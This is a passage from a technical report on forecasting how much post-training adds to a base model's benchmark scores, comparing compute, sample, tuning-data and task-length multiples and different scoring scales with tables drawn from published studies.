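If accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the multiple is 10 raised to the power of the gain in points divided by the points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. Since 1,700 is 10^3.23, fine-tuning on MATH gained 3.23 times as many points as a tenfold increase in PaLM's compute did. With majority voting the exponent is 6.08, so the gain in accuracy was a little under twice as large, but the multiple was 700 times as large. On GSM8K, where PaLM improved a lot with size, the exponents are only 0.70 and 0.78.

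A flat base curve therefore inflates the multiple even when the post-training gain is ordinary. The PaLM models' curve on MATH was nearly flat because they solved very few of the problems, and scores near the bottom of an S-shaped curve hardly rise as compute increases. Suppose base models score 2% at some level of compute and 6% at ten times that level, and post-training raises the first model to 14%. A straight line in accuracy gives a multiple of 1,000, because the 12-point gain is three times the 4 points that a tenfold increase in compute added. A straight line in log-odds gives 66 from the same scores, because it implies that the base model's accuracy will rise faster with further compute.

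Extrapolation adds to the problem. The PaLM models in the comparison cover a 67-fold range of compute, and nobody had trained a base PaLM with anything near 1,700 times the compute of the smallest one. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on MATH, so the data directly support a multiple above 67. Any more specific estimate depends on the assumed shape of the line.

A curve can also rest on too little data. One paper's estimate for LATS, a method that has an agent search through possible sequences of actions, used only two base points. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, with roughly ten times the compute. LATS scored 39 points higher than an earlier agent method, which at that rate is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. The paper calls this estimate very uncertain.

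If the base curve slopes downwards, the multiple is meaningless. The paper's second analysis of chain-of-thought prompting estimated the base curve on eight tests by drawing a line between the scores of models with 52 and 175 billion parameters. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the larger model did worse than the smaller one without chain of thought, and the formula gave a multiple of 0.05. That implies chain of thought was as harmful as cutting compute by 95%, but it raised the larger model's accuracy by more than ten points. The other seven tests gave multiples from 1.2 to 2.0, far lower than the bounds of 9 and above found earlier on several tests with PaLM. The paper attributes the difference partly to the tasks, which were less mathematical, and partly to the models, because the largest PaLM had seen too little data for its size. More data would have improved that model and made the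 base curve steeper.

At the other extreme, a base model may be unable to do a task at any scale. Many agent tasks require running code or browsing the web, which a bare language model can't do. The base curve then never reaches the post-trained score, so the multiple is undefined.

### Estimates for reasoning models

In 2025, Epoch AI used S-shaped curves to estimate the value of reasoning training, the RL stage that produces reasoning models. An S-shaped curve flattens at the bottom and top, so it is less likely to produce multiples in the millions. For OpenAI's models, Epoch AI fitted the curve to scores against pre-training compute, found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute of the model without reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1's score corresponded to about 9 times GPT-4o's pre-training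 compute.

They repeated this on two mathematics benchmarks (the hardest level of MATH and a mock version of the AIME competition) and for other pairs of models. The estimates ranged from about 1 to 100, centred near 10. That range is wide for forecasting. On a task with a slope of 1.35 logits per tenfold increase in compute, a checkpoint scoring 30% would reach 62% with a multiple of 10, but the full range of multiples would give scores from 30% to 86%.

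Part of the spread comes from differences between benchmarks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest reasoning budget, the multiple was four times as high on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models had larger multiples on the mock AIME than on MATH, while Anthropic's had the reverse, so a forecaster could not have used one developer's results to predict which test would benefit more for the other.

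Beyond those three tests, Epoch AI compared average scores with and without reasoning training on every benchmark with suitable pairs. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the rest rose by more than five points. Guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction were among the tasks that hardly benefited, so the multiple for them is close to 1. Epoch AI suggests that RL tends to work best where a program can check the answer, though it notes exceptions.

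The pairs are partly guesswork. OpenAI has not said which model o3 was built on, and Epoch AI notes that it may have been GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. For Anthropic, the researchers had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. Kaplan's later figures support that assumption, since they show nearly identical pre-training results for the two models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, reports that GPT-4o and o1 also had almost the same pre-training loss.

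Reasoning models also use more compute on each answer. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking, and found that the two contributed about equally. A total multiple of 10 would split into two factors of roughly 3.2. A multiple measured on a model with one reasoning budget therefore doesn't apply to a model with a different budget.

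These estimates measure what one more stage of post-training added to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models had already been through other kinds of post-training, so the estimates are not gaps between base and post-trained models. If a forecaster has a multiple for every stage, each measured on top of the stages before it, multiplying them gives the total. Multiplying figures measured separately on the base model could overstate the total, because methods aimed at the same task may overlap, as Davidson and colleagues suspected.

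### The limits of a single reference

A reference curve can only measure models whose scores fall within its range. This limit is easy to see in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that uses a different kind of compute multiple. *TasteVal* tested how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results, while another AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one GPU. The multiplier is the experimental compute that the best human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute that the AI model needed. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. It doesn't measure the models' training compute or gaps from post-training, but it also uses a reference curve to convert scores into compute.

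The expert's curve starts at the score of the expert's first submission. Every AI run that finishes below that score gets the same multiplier, whether it fell just short or failed completely. If a model passes the expert's best score, its multiplier reflects how soon it did so but not how far beyond it went. Base-model curves have both problems. Below a certain amount of compute, all base models score at chance, so a checkpoint at chance could correspond to any amount of compute in that range. Above the best base model's score, the curve has to be extrapolated.

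Jaffe and Sherburn dealt with this by using three references at different levels: GPT-4, the human experts and Claude Opus 5.0. They compared each model with the reference closest to it in release date, then linked neighbouring references through models that could be measured against both. A forecaster with a very weak checkpoint could do something similar with an easier test, on which the checkpoint scores well above chance. But linking adds error. The ratio between two neighbouring references varied up to ninefold from task to task, so Jaffe and Sherburn estimated it separately for each task and had to assume it was the same at every score.

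Their results also show how much a compute scale can affect the conclusions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3 but a final score only 1.14 times the expert's (with a deliberately naive solution counting as zero). Scores rise slowly late in a run, so a small lead in score corresponds to many hours of compute. Measured by compute, progress sped up sharply in December 2025, with the doubling time falling from 14 months to 3. Measured by final score, the same runs showed no statistically significant change, with a doubling time of 14.6 months throughout. Neither measure is wrong, but they lead to very different conclusions about whether progress was accelerating.

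### When the training recipe changes

A multiple of training compute has a fixed meaning only if the training method stays the same. If a developer finds a method that produces the same base model with a third of the compute, ten times the compute under the new method produces what thirty times would have produced under the old one. A forecaster who places a new checkpoint on an old curve by its actual compute will underestimate its performance. Placing the checkpoint by its base score avoids this error, for the same reason that it helped with unfinished runs.

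Changing recipes also distort the curve. Later models in a family usually have both more compute and better algorithms. A curve of their scores against compute includes the gains from both, so it overstates the effect of compute and makes the post-training multiple too small. Epoch AI gives this as a reason why its estimates for reasoning training may be too low. Models that are not compute-optimal can cause errors in either direction. If the largest model had too little data for its size, as with PaLM, the curve is too flat and the multiple too high. If the smallest model had more data than was optimal, it used more compute than its score required, so the curve is too steep and the multiple too low.

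Outsiders rarely know how much compute a commercial model used. Radar Digital reports Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, but this is only an upper limit for a group of models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee clarified that the total includes RL. The C in the formula should cover only pre-training. If RL made up half of a model's total, dividing by the total instead would halve the multiple.

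Post-training methods also change, so a multiple goes out of date even when the base curve doesn't. Ivanov found a yearly gain at equal base-model perplexity that is about half the overall yearly improvement of the best open-weight reasoning models. A multiple from a two-year-old reference pair would miss two years of post-training improvement.

Replacing compute with pre-training loss avoids several of these problems. Kaplan describes this loss as a useful predictor of a model's strength after pre-training. The forecaster fits base scores against loss and estimates how far the loss would have to fall for a base model to match the post-trained score. An unfinished run, an unusual balance of size and data, and a better algorithm all affect the loss directly, so the forecaster doesn't need to know the compute.

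The figures oaoage lists allow a rough version of this for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904 and scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index, while GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, so a 0.028 drop in loss went with a 10-point gain. The reasoning model o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 142.5. At the rate above, that 15.5-point gain would have required a drop in loss of about 0.043. The rate comes from only two models, whose post-training may also have differed, so it has the same weakness as the two-point estimate for LATS. It also applies only within one company, because each developer measures loss on its own code, which makes the values incomparable between developers.

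## Multiples of samples, tuning data and task length

Without a trustworthy compute curve, a forecaster can express the gap as a multiple of something easier to measure: the number of attempts at each problem, the number of fine-tuning examples, or the length of task a model can finish.

### Counting attempts instead of compute

Post-training often lets a model solve on the first attempt a problem that the base model would solve eventually. The sample multiple, K, is the number of attempts at which the base model's pass@k equals the post-trained model's pass@1, its ordinary single-attempt accuracy. If the base model solves problem i with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − pᵢ)^k. Over the whole test,

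pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)^k.

When every problem has the same success rate, K = ln(1 − a) / ln(1 − b). A rise from 10% to 40% gives ln(0.60) / ln(0.90) = 4.85, so post-training is equivalent to about five attempts by the base model. With the same K, a new checkpoint at 30% would reach 1 − 0.70^4.85 = 82%, ten points above the log-odds forecast. In the template from the start of the report, this scale is g(p) = ln[−ln(1 − p)]. When the base model rarely solves a problem, a few attempts multiply its success rate by nearly K, so the scale behaves like a success ratio, except that its forecasts cannot exceed 100%.

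The forecaster gives the new checkpoint K attempts at each problem and uses its pass@K as the forecast. This requires no formula, even though real problems have different success rates.

Measuring the gap in multiples of samples only works where lucky guesses are rare. On a four-option test, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. Pass@k also credits the model if any attempt is correct, but a user who can't check the answers will find it harder to pick out the correct one.

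### Why rare successes decide the answer

Suppose again that post-training raises accuracy to 40%. The number of attempts the base model needs depends on how its successes are spread over the problems:

| Base model's success rates | Base accuracy | Attempts needed to reach 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on every problem | 10% | 4.85 |
| 45% on a fifth of problems, 1.25% on the rest | 10% | 23 |
| 45% on a fifth of problems, 0.125% on the rest | 9.1% | 230 |
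| 45% on a fifth of problems, 0% on the rest | 9% | No number is enough |

In the second and third rows, the model has solved practically all of the easier fifth within about ten attempts. All later gains come from problems it almost never solves. Cutting the success rate on those problems by a factor of ten lowers base accuracy by less than a point, which a 1,000-item test could easily fail to detect, but makes K ten times as large.

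Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved a general version in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* On any single problem, the chance of failing all k attempts falls exponentially with k. But if the density of success rates p is proportional to p^(γ−1) near zero, the share of problems still unsolved falls only as k^(−γ). Halving that share takes 2^(1/γ) times as many attempts, which is 4 times for γ = 0.5 and 16 times for γ = 0.25.

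These rare successes are also the hardest to measure. If a model's true success rate on each problem is 0.125%, it will fail all 64 attempts on 92% of the problems. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a smooth distribution to the success rates, including those of problems with no observed success. In simulations, this method estimated the exponent γ with roughly a tenth of the error of a line fitted to the pass@k curve. A large K is still an extrapolation unless someone has run that many attempts.

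### Base models that overtake their RL versions

The best-known use of pass@k on base and post-trained models comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They studied RL in which a program checks each answer, using tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. To estimate pass@k, they drew n attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged

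1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong.

RL models did better on a single attempt, but base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and usually went ahead. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-7B at three points in one RL run, on held-out problems from Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and on MATH500:

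| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| RL, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| RL, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| RL, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The table has no scores between 1 and 256 attempts, so estimating K requires an assumption. If the base model's success rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) that matches both of its scores, K for the 150-step model is about 4 on Omni-MATH and 9 on MATH500. Yue and colleagues instead report the sampling efficiency gap, which is the base model's pass@256 minus the RL model's pass@1. For the 150-step model, this gap is 44 points on Omni-MATH. It shows how much the base model could gain from 256 attempts rather than the value of the RL.

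They conclude that RL makes the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. The RL model solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's wider range. The researchers read its answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

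The base models in the study got no solved examples in their prompts, which probably lowered their single-attempt scores and so raised K. K also depends on the training method. The finding is about RL, whereas a model fine-tuned on worked solutions from a stronger model stayed above its base model across the whole pass@k curve.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes the interpretation, arguing that RL encourages correct reasoning even when pass@k does not improve. Other replies report cases where pass@k did improve.

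Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) give the most relevant reply for checkpoints in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They trained a one-billion-parameter model and applied RL to checkpoints saved along the way. On GSM8K, RL applied directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, the RL stage raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32, as in the earlier study. They infer that SFT, not RL, narrows the model. I find this reply only partly convincing because they stopped at 32 attempts, and many of the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found appeared only with more attempts. They also found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL tend to have a higher pass@k after it. This correlation between levels gives some support to a correction based on attempts, but it doesn't show that K is constant.

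In some cases the starting model doesn't catch up within the number of attempts tested. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that an instruction-tuned Qwen model solved none of a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts, but solved all of them after RL in stages. K is then above 128, with no upper limit. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications for programs. After SFT alone, the model solved 85.7% of problems within 256 attempts, and after RL it solved 88.2% within 8. The SFT model would therefore need more than 32 times as many attempts to match the RL model. The multiple was smaller in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), where an RL-tuned model reached 93.3% on the 2024 AIME in eight attempts and the alternatives needed two to four times as many.

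*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. In controlled experiments, RL raised pass@128 only if pre-training had covered the task thinly and the RL problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Standard mathematics and coding tests don't meet the first condition. If this is right, a K measured on school mathematics is of little use for predicting K on an unfamiliar task.

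The dispute matters less for a gap correction, because K exists whenever the base model's pass@k eventually reaches the post-trained model's *single-attempt* score, which can happen even if RL has also taught the model to solve new problems. The bigger difficulty is that RL isn't worth the same number of attempts on every problem, even within one test. Yue and colleagues found that RL moved many problems towards a 100% success rate but also increased the number at 0%.

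### Multiples of tuning data

*No Second Run* measures what it calls learning aptitude, or how fast a model improves as it sees more fine-tuning data. The team fine-tuned different base models on the same examples, tested them at intervals, and fitted

score = b + k log₁₀(N / N₀).

N is the amount of tuning data and N₀ the amount at the first test. In this formula, b is the fitted score at N₀, and k is a slope, the points gained for each tenfold increase in data. Solving for N gives the data needed to reach a target score s*:

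N* = N₀ × 10^((s* − b) / k).

Dividing one model's N* by another's gives a data multiple, which depends on the target score unless the two models' slopes are equal. The team compared its own model, 801-30B-A3B, with Qwen3-30B-A3B on BFCL, a test of calling software functions. At step 55, 801-30B-A3B scored 31.32 and Qwen3 scored 40.04, but their slopes were 8.62 and 3.33. Taking those first scores as b, 801-30B-A3B would need 4.5 times as much data as Qwen3 to reach 42 points, but about a third as much to reach 48.

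The straight line is only a rough fit. On the same assumption, the two models would have equal scores near step 2,450, but the team's model led at every shared test from step 697. A straight line in log data also can't describe a score that hasn't started to change. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software tasks, Qwen3 scored zero on its first three tests, up to step 120.

A more basic problem with using the curve to measure the gap is that the untuned base model has N = 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the team left it out of the fit. A data multiple can compare two amounts of tuning or two tuned models, but not a tuned model with its untuned base.

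A forecaster can still use the curve to extend a light SFT. The forecaster tunes the new checkpoint on the first N₀ of data, measures its score, and adds k log₁₀(N / N₀), where k is the slope from an earlier checkpoint. This assumes that both checkpoints gain the same number of points from the same additional data, so it adds a constant accuracy difference to a tuned score. It is not known whether slopes carry over from one checkpoint to another. The team compared only different models and left checkpoints of a single run to future work.

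### Multiples of task length

For AI agents, the usual unit of progress is the length of task they can complete. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half of the time, where length means how long the task takes a human. With t for task length and h for the horizon, the fitted curve is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β(ln h − ln t).

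This is the two-parameter model from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of a fitted difficulty and a slope β for each AI model. Now let post-training add D to the log-odds of every task:

β(ln h − ln t) + D = β[ln(h × e^(D/β)) − ln t].

Adding D to the log-odds of success on every task keeps the form of the curve and multiplies the horizon h by e^(D/β). This factor doesn't depend on the original horizon.

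Any two points on the curve determine the slope. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) cites METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Since 80% means odds of 4 to 1, β = ln(4) / ln(59/15) = 1.01. With a slope this close to 1, the horizon multiple nearly equals the odds ratio, so a sixfold rise in odds would raise the 59-minute horizon to just under six hours. With a slope of 0.6, the same rise would multiply the horizon by 20.

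If post-training changes β, the multiple depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. Suppose the 50% horizon rises from 10 minutes to 60 while β falls from 1 to 0.7. The 80% horizon then rises from 2.5 minutes to 8.3, a multiple of 3.3 instead of 6. Reporting both multiples only partly solves this, because a two-parameter curve can't fit its top and bottom separately, as METR (2026) warned in a note on the limits of time horizons. As a result, doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

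The fitting method also affects task-length multiples. In March, METR (2026) reported that a penalty term in its regression had made all the curves slightly too shallow, which tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones. Such an error inflates any multiple between a weak model and a strong one.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A horizon multiple measured on a checkpoint in the 2-to-30-minute range would be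 too high for a checkpoint with a longer horizon.

As with compute multiples, a base checkpoint that can't operate the tools at all leaves the horizon multiple undefined.

### Separating better training from longer answers

Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain. The philosopher Toby Ord used the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) but attributed a smaller share to training, because the reasoning model's answers were about twice as long as its predecessor's even with extended thinking turned off. Epoch AI had mentioned this difference but had not adjusted its figures for it.

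Ord plotted the reasoning model's accuracy against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through the points. At the older model's answer length, the gap between the line and the older model's accuracy is the gain from RL. The rest of the rise, up to the longest answers, is the gain from inference, the computation a model does when it answers.

| Test | Gain from RL at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
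|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The method depends on a straight line, which can't hold near 0% or 100%. Ord reports that with S-shaped curves, the RL gain is still well below the other gain. Like Epoch AI, he used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the starting model, so the table covers only the reasoning stage.

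The 28 points on MATH required both the training and the extra tokens. RL taught the model to make good use of answers up to 30 times as long, so letting the older model write more would not have been enough. Ord's division mainly shows which part of the gain depends on using more tokens for every question.

The gap on MATH was 6 points with short answers and 34 with longer ones. A forecaster who applies the 34-point figure to a setting that allows only short answers will overestimate the gap by 28 points, even if the accuracy difference is otherwise constant. A gap therefore needs to be reported with the inference budget for both the base and post-trained scores.

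Tokens are only part of that budget. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of rounds in which an agent could interact with its environment. On one set of comparison questions, starting from a single attempt with no interaction:

| Model | Gain from a second attempt | Gain from one round of interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 points | 26.3 points |
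| After SFT | 8.5 points | 12.5 points |
| After RL | 3.0 points | 20.6 points |

A second attempt increases the gap between the base and SFT models by 8 points, while a round of interaction reduces it by nearly 14. A usable budget statement would give the tokens per answer, the number of attempts, the number of rounds of interaction, and how the system picks its final answer. If the forecast is for a safety threshold, the right budget is the largest a determined user could afford, which may be well above what the developer used for its published scores.

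## How the gap has varied across tasks and checkpoints

Most published gaps are differences in accuracy points, and researchers seldom check whether their findings would hold on another scale. Every scale keeps scores in the same order, so a drop in score after post-training is a drop on any scale, and a rank correlation between base and post-trained scores stays the same. But which of two gaps is larger depends on the scale whenever the success ratio and the failure ratio rank them differently.

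### Mathematics and instruction following gain most

The broadest comparison of tasks comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used about 5,000 models with existing scores and more than 2,000 that they evaluated themselves. For each of six benchmarks they estimated a capability boundary, the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of pre-training compute do not exceed. They fitted it as an S-shaped curve:

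boundary = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(u + vz)).

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute, the curve runs from y₀ up to y₀ + L, and u and v set its position and steepness. They measured the gap in two ways, both in accuracy points. One is the boundary minus a base model's score at the same compute. The other is the score of a base model's best post-trained version minus the base model's own score.

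| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 operations | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Large |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in MATH | 53.9% | Large |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Small |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 56.3% | Small |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Small |
| GPQA | PhD-level science | 42.4% | Small |

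The same pattern appeared throughout the range of compute they studied.

The gap is larger on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro whichever scale is used. At 10^24 operations, the boundaries for the two benchmarks are nearly equal, but base models are close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro and far below it on MATH Level 5, so a model has to gain more on MATH Level 5 to reach about the same level.

GPQA is less clear because guessing among its four options earns 25%. If base models at this compute scored 30% on GPQA and 25% on MATH Level 5 (both invented scores), reaching the boundary would add 12 points on GPQA and 29 on MATH Level 5. After correction for guessing, though, the GPQA score would rise from 6.7% to 23.2%, a shift of 1.44 logits, compared with 1.25 on MATH Level 5. When base models score near chance, a small gap in points may be a large gap in log-odds.

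Both measures describe the best results, so they overstate what an ordinary post-training run would add. The second is also sensitive to single models. One version of Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best version scored 8%, so including it raises that base model's gap by 40 points. Base scores also make the gap somewhat irregular, because they fell as compute increased more often than the post-trained boundary did.

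Estimates of the gap on mathematics also go out of date faster. Zhang and colleagues fitted boundaries to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of new models under the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent IFEval, more new models than expected exceeded it. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, their estimate of the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Better base models account for part of both increases.

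On some tasks the gap is negative. Bansal and colleagues trained their small model on mathematics problems, then tested it on six benchmarks outside mathematics. SFT lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, while RL left it essentially unchanged. No choice of unit would turn the SFT result into a gain, so a forecaster who applied the mathematics gap to these benchmarks would get the direction wrong.

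### The same scores on four scales

Zhang and colleagues' results show how the gap varies in points. Seeing how it varies on other scales requires both scores for each test. Yue and colleagues published both for Qwen2.5-7B before and after RL. The accuracies below are theirs, after 150 steps of RL, and the gaps are new calculations from them:

| Test | Base | After RL | Difference | Success ratio | Failure ratio | Log-odds shift |
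|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 10.2% | 25.1% | 14.9 points | 2.5 | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| MATH500 | 34.5% | 74.4% | 39.9 points | 2.2 | 0.39 | 1.71 |

RL helped more on MATH500 by three of the four measures, but more on Omni-MATH by the fourth, the success ratio. All four measures have different values on the two tests, even though both tests cover mathematics and the model and RL run were the same.

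Comparing several models is possible for the RL stage alone. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, trained more than 100 models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch. They completed the learning-rate schedule for each one, which avoids the penalty that unfinished runs suffer. Their base models took cloze tests and their post-trained models wrote out full solutions, so the scores contain no reference pair for the whole of post-training. They do give accuracy before and after RL for five models that differ in size and in the amount of general pre-training. All five then trained on the same 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, before SFT. The accuracies are averages over GSM8K-Platinum (a cleaned-up GSM8K) and MATH, with one answer per problem, and the gaps are again new calculations:

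| Parameters | General pre-training tokens | After SFT | After SFT and RL | Difference | Success ratio | Failure ratio | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% | 5.9 points | 1.49 | 0.933 | 0.47 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% | 4.7 points | 1.37 | 0.946 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% | 6.0 points | 1.43 | 0.930 | 0.43 |
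| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% | 4.4 points | 1.39 | 0.950 | 0.38 |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% | 5.8 points | 1.26 | 0.926 | 0.31 |

Which model gained most from RL depends on the scale. The 1-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 320 billion tokens gained the most points, the 1-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 80 billion tokens had the largest success ratio and log-odds shift, and the 4-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 160 billion tokens removed the largest share of its failures. For the two 4-billion-parameter models, doubling the pre-training tokens increased the gain from RL in points and by the failure ratio, but reduced it by the success ratio and in log-odds.

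I would not read much into the ranking. On a test of 5,000 problems, each gap would have a standard error of about 0.7 points if its two scores were independent, so gaps of 4.4 and 6.0 points are not clearly different. The table covers a narrow range of scores, and every scale looks fairly steady over such a range.

It also gives a lower bound on a compute multiple. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion general tokens reached 18.0% after RL, while the same model trained on 320 billion general tokens reached 14.1% without RL. RL therefore helped more than a fourfold increase in general pre-training, or a 2.8-fold increase if the mathematics stage is counted.

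The RL problems were all mathematical. On four tests of other kinds of reasoning, the average gain was smaller for every model, between 1.7 and 4.4 points. Random guessing would get many answers right on some of those tests (StrategyQA's questions are yes-or-no), so ratios and log-odds calculated from the published average would be misleading.

### A base score that stalled while the tuned score rose

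The best evidence on checkpoints from a single large run is in *No Second Run*, where the team gave 23 checkpoints a light SFT. Earlier checkpoints were worse at following instructions, so the first 13 had two passes through the SFT data and the last 10 had one. These are all the published pairs:

| Step (two passes) | Base average | After SFT | Step (one pass) | Base average | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
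| 63,000 | 58.74 | 62.22 | 225,000 | 64.05 | 69.62 |
| 66,000 | 59.20 | 62.55 | 240,000 | 65.08 | 70.33 |
| 72,000 | 59.25 | 62.80 | 243,000 | 64.59 | 70.54 |
| 87,000 | 59.20 | 63.83 | 255,000 | 64.72 | 71.43 |
| 96,000 | 59.31 | 64.70 | 270,000 | 65.26 | 71.86 |
| 102,000 | 60.21 | 63.79 | 285,000 | 65.22 | 72.01 |
| 108,000 | 59.59 | 64.64 | 300,000 | 64.90 | 72.49 |
| 123,000 | 60.96 | 65.34 | 315,000 | 64.93 | 72.53 |
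| 138,000 | 60.94 | 65.98 | 330,000 | 64.90 | 72.04 |
| 159,000 | 61.41 | 66.22 | 345,000 | 65.21 | 72.93 |
| 180,000 | 61.31 | 65.98 | | | |
| 195,000 | 60.92 | 66.61 | | | |
| 210,000 | 60.76 | 66.83 | | | |

The table includes the reversal from the start of the report, in which the base average fell between steps 159,000 and 210,000 while the SFT average rose by 0.61. In the second group, the base average barely changed over a longer period, from 65.08 at step 240,000 to 65.21 at step 345,000, while the score after SFT rose from 70.33 to 72.93.

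The rank correlation between base and SFT scores is 0.796 in the first group and 0.438 in the second. Ranking the checkpoints by how long they had trained gives a correlation with the SFT score of 0.96 in both groups (a new calculation from the table). Late in this run, the base average did not reflect progress that the step count did. These correlations would be the same on any scale, so a change of unit cannot remove the reversals in rank between base and SFT scores.

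However, the base average covers 22 benchmarks and the SFT average covers a different 13, so the reversal doesn't prove that the gap grew on any single benchmark. The base model may have stopped improving on the first set while its score on the second, like the SFT model's, kept rising. Over nine tenths of the SFT data was mathematics, science and code, which may also have helped on some benchmarks more than others.

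Each checkpoint has only one SFT run, so the best indication of the noise is the variation within the table. Little should have changed between steps 96,000 and 102,000, yet the SFT average fell by 0.91 and the base average rose by 0.90. A rise of 0.61 between two checkpoints could therefore easily be noise. The steady climb over each group is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Whether the gap grows during pre-training

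Two studies applied RL to checkpoints from different points in pre-training and measured the result on the same tests as before.

Bansal and colleagues applied RL to a 1-billion-parameter model after only 4 billion tokens of a 50-billion-token run. Its GSM8K score rose from about 2% to about 18%, which is a gain of 16 points, a ninefold increase in successes, a failure ratio of 0.84, or a shift of 2.4 logits. The success ratio is the least certain of these, because "about 2%" could mean anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, which would put the ratio between about 7 and 12.

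The prompts also differed. The base checkpoints got eight solved examples because they couldn't reliably follow instructions, while the post-trained models got none. This is probably fairer to the base checkpoints than giving them no examples, but it breaks the matching rule for a reference pair.

The 16-point gain also depends on the random seed. For some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL succeeded with one seed and failed with another, and the published curves show the successful seeds. At 4 billion tokens, an unsuccessful run hardly improved single-attempt accuracy and lowered pass@32. Training reward looked almost identical in both runs, so the failure could not be detected from it. The problem had disappeared by 10 billion tokens. A single reference pair from a very early checkpoint could therefore show a gap of 16 points or almost none.

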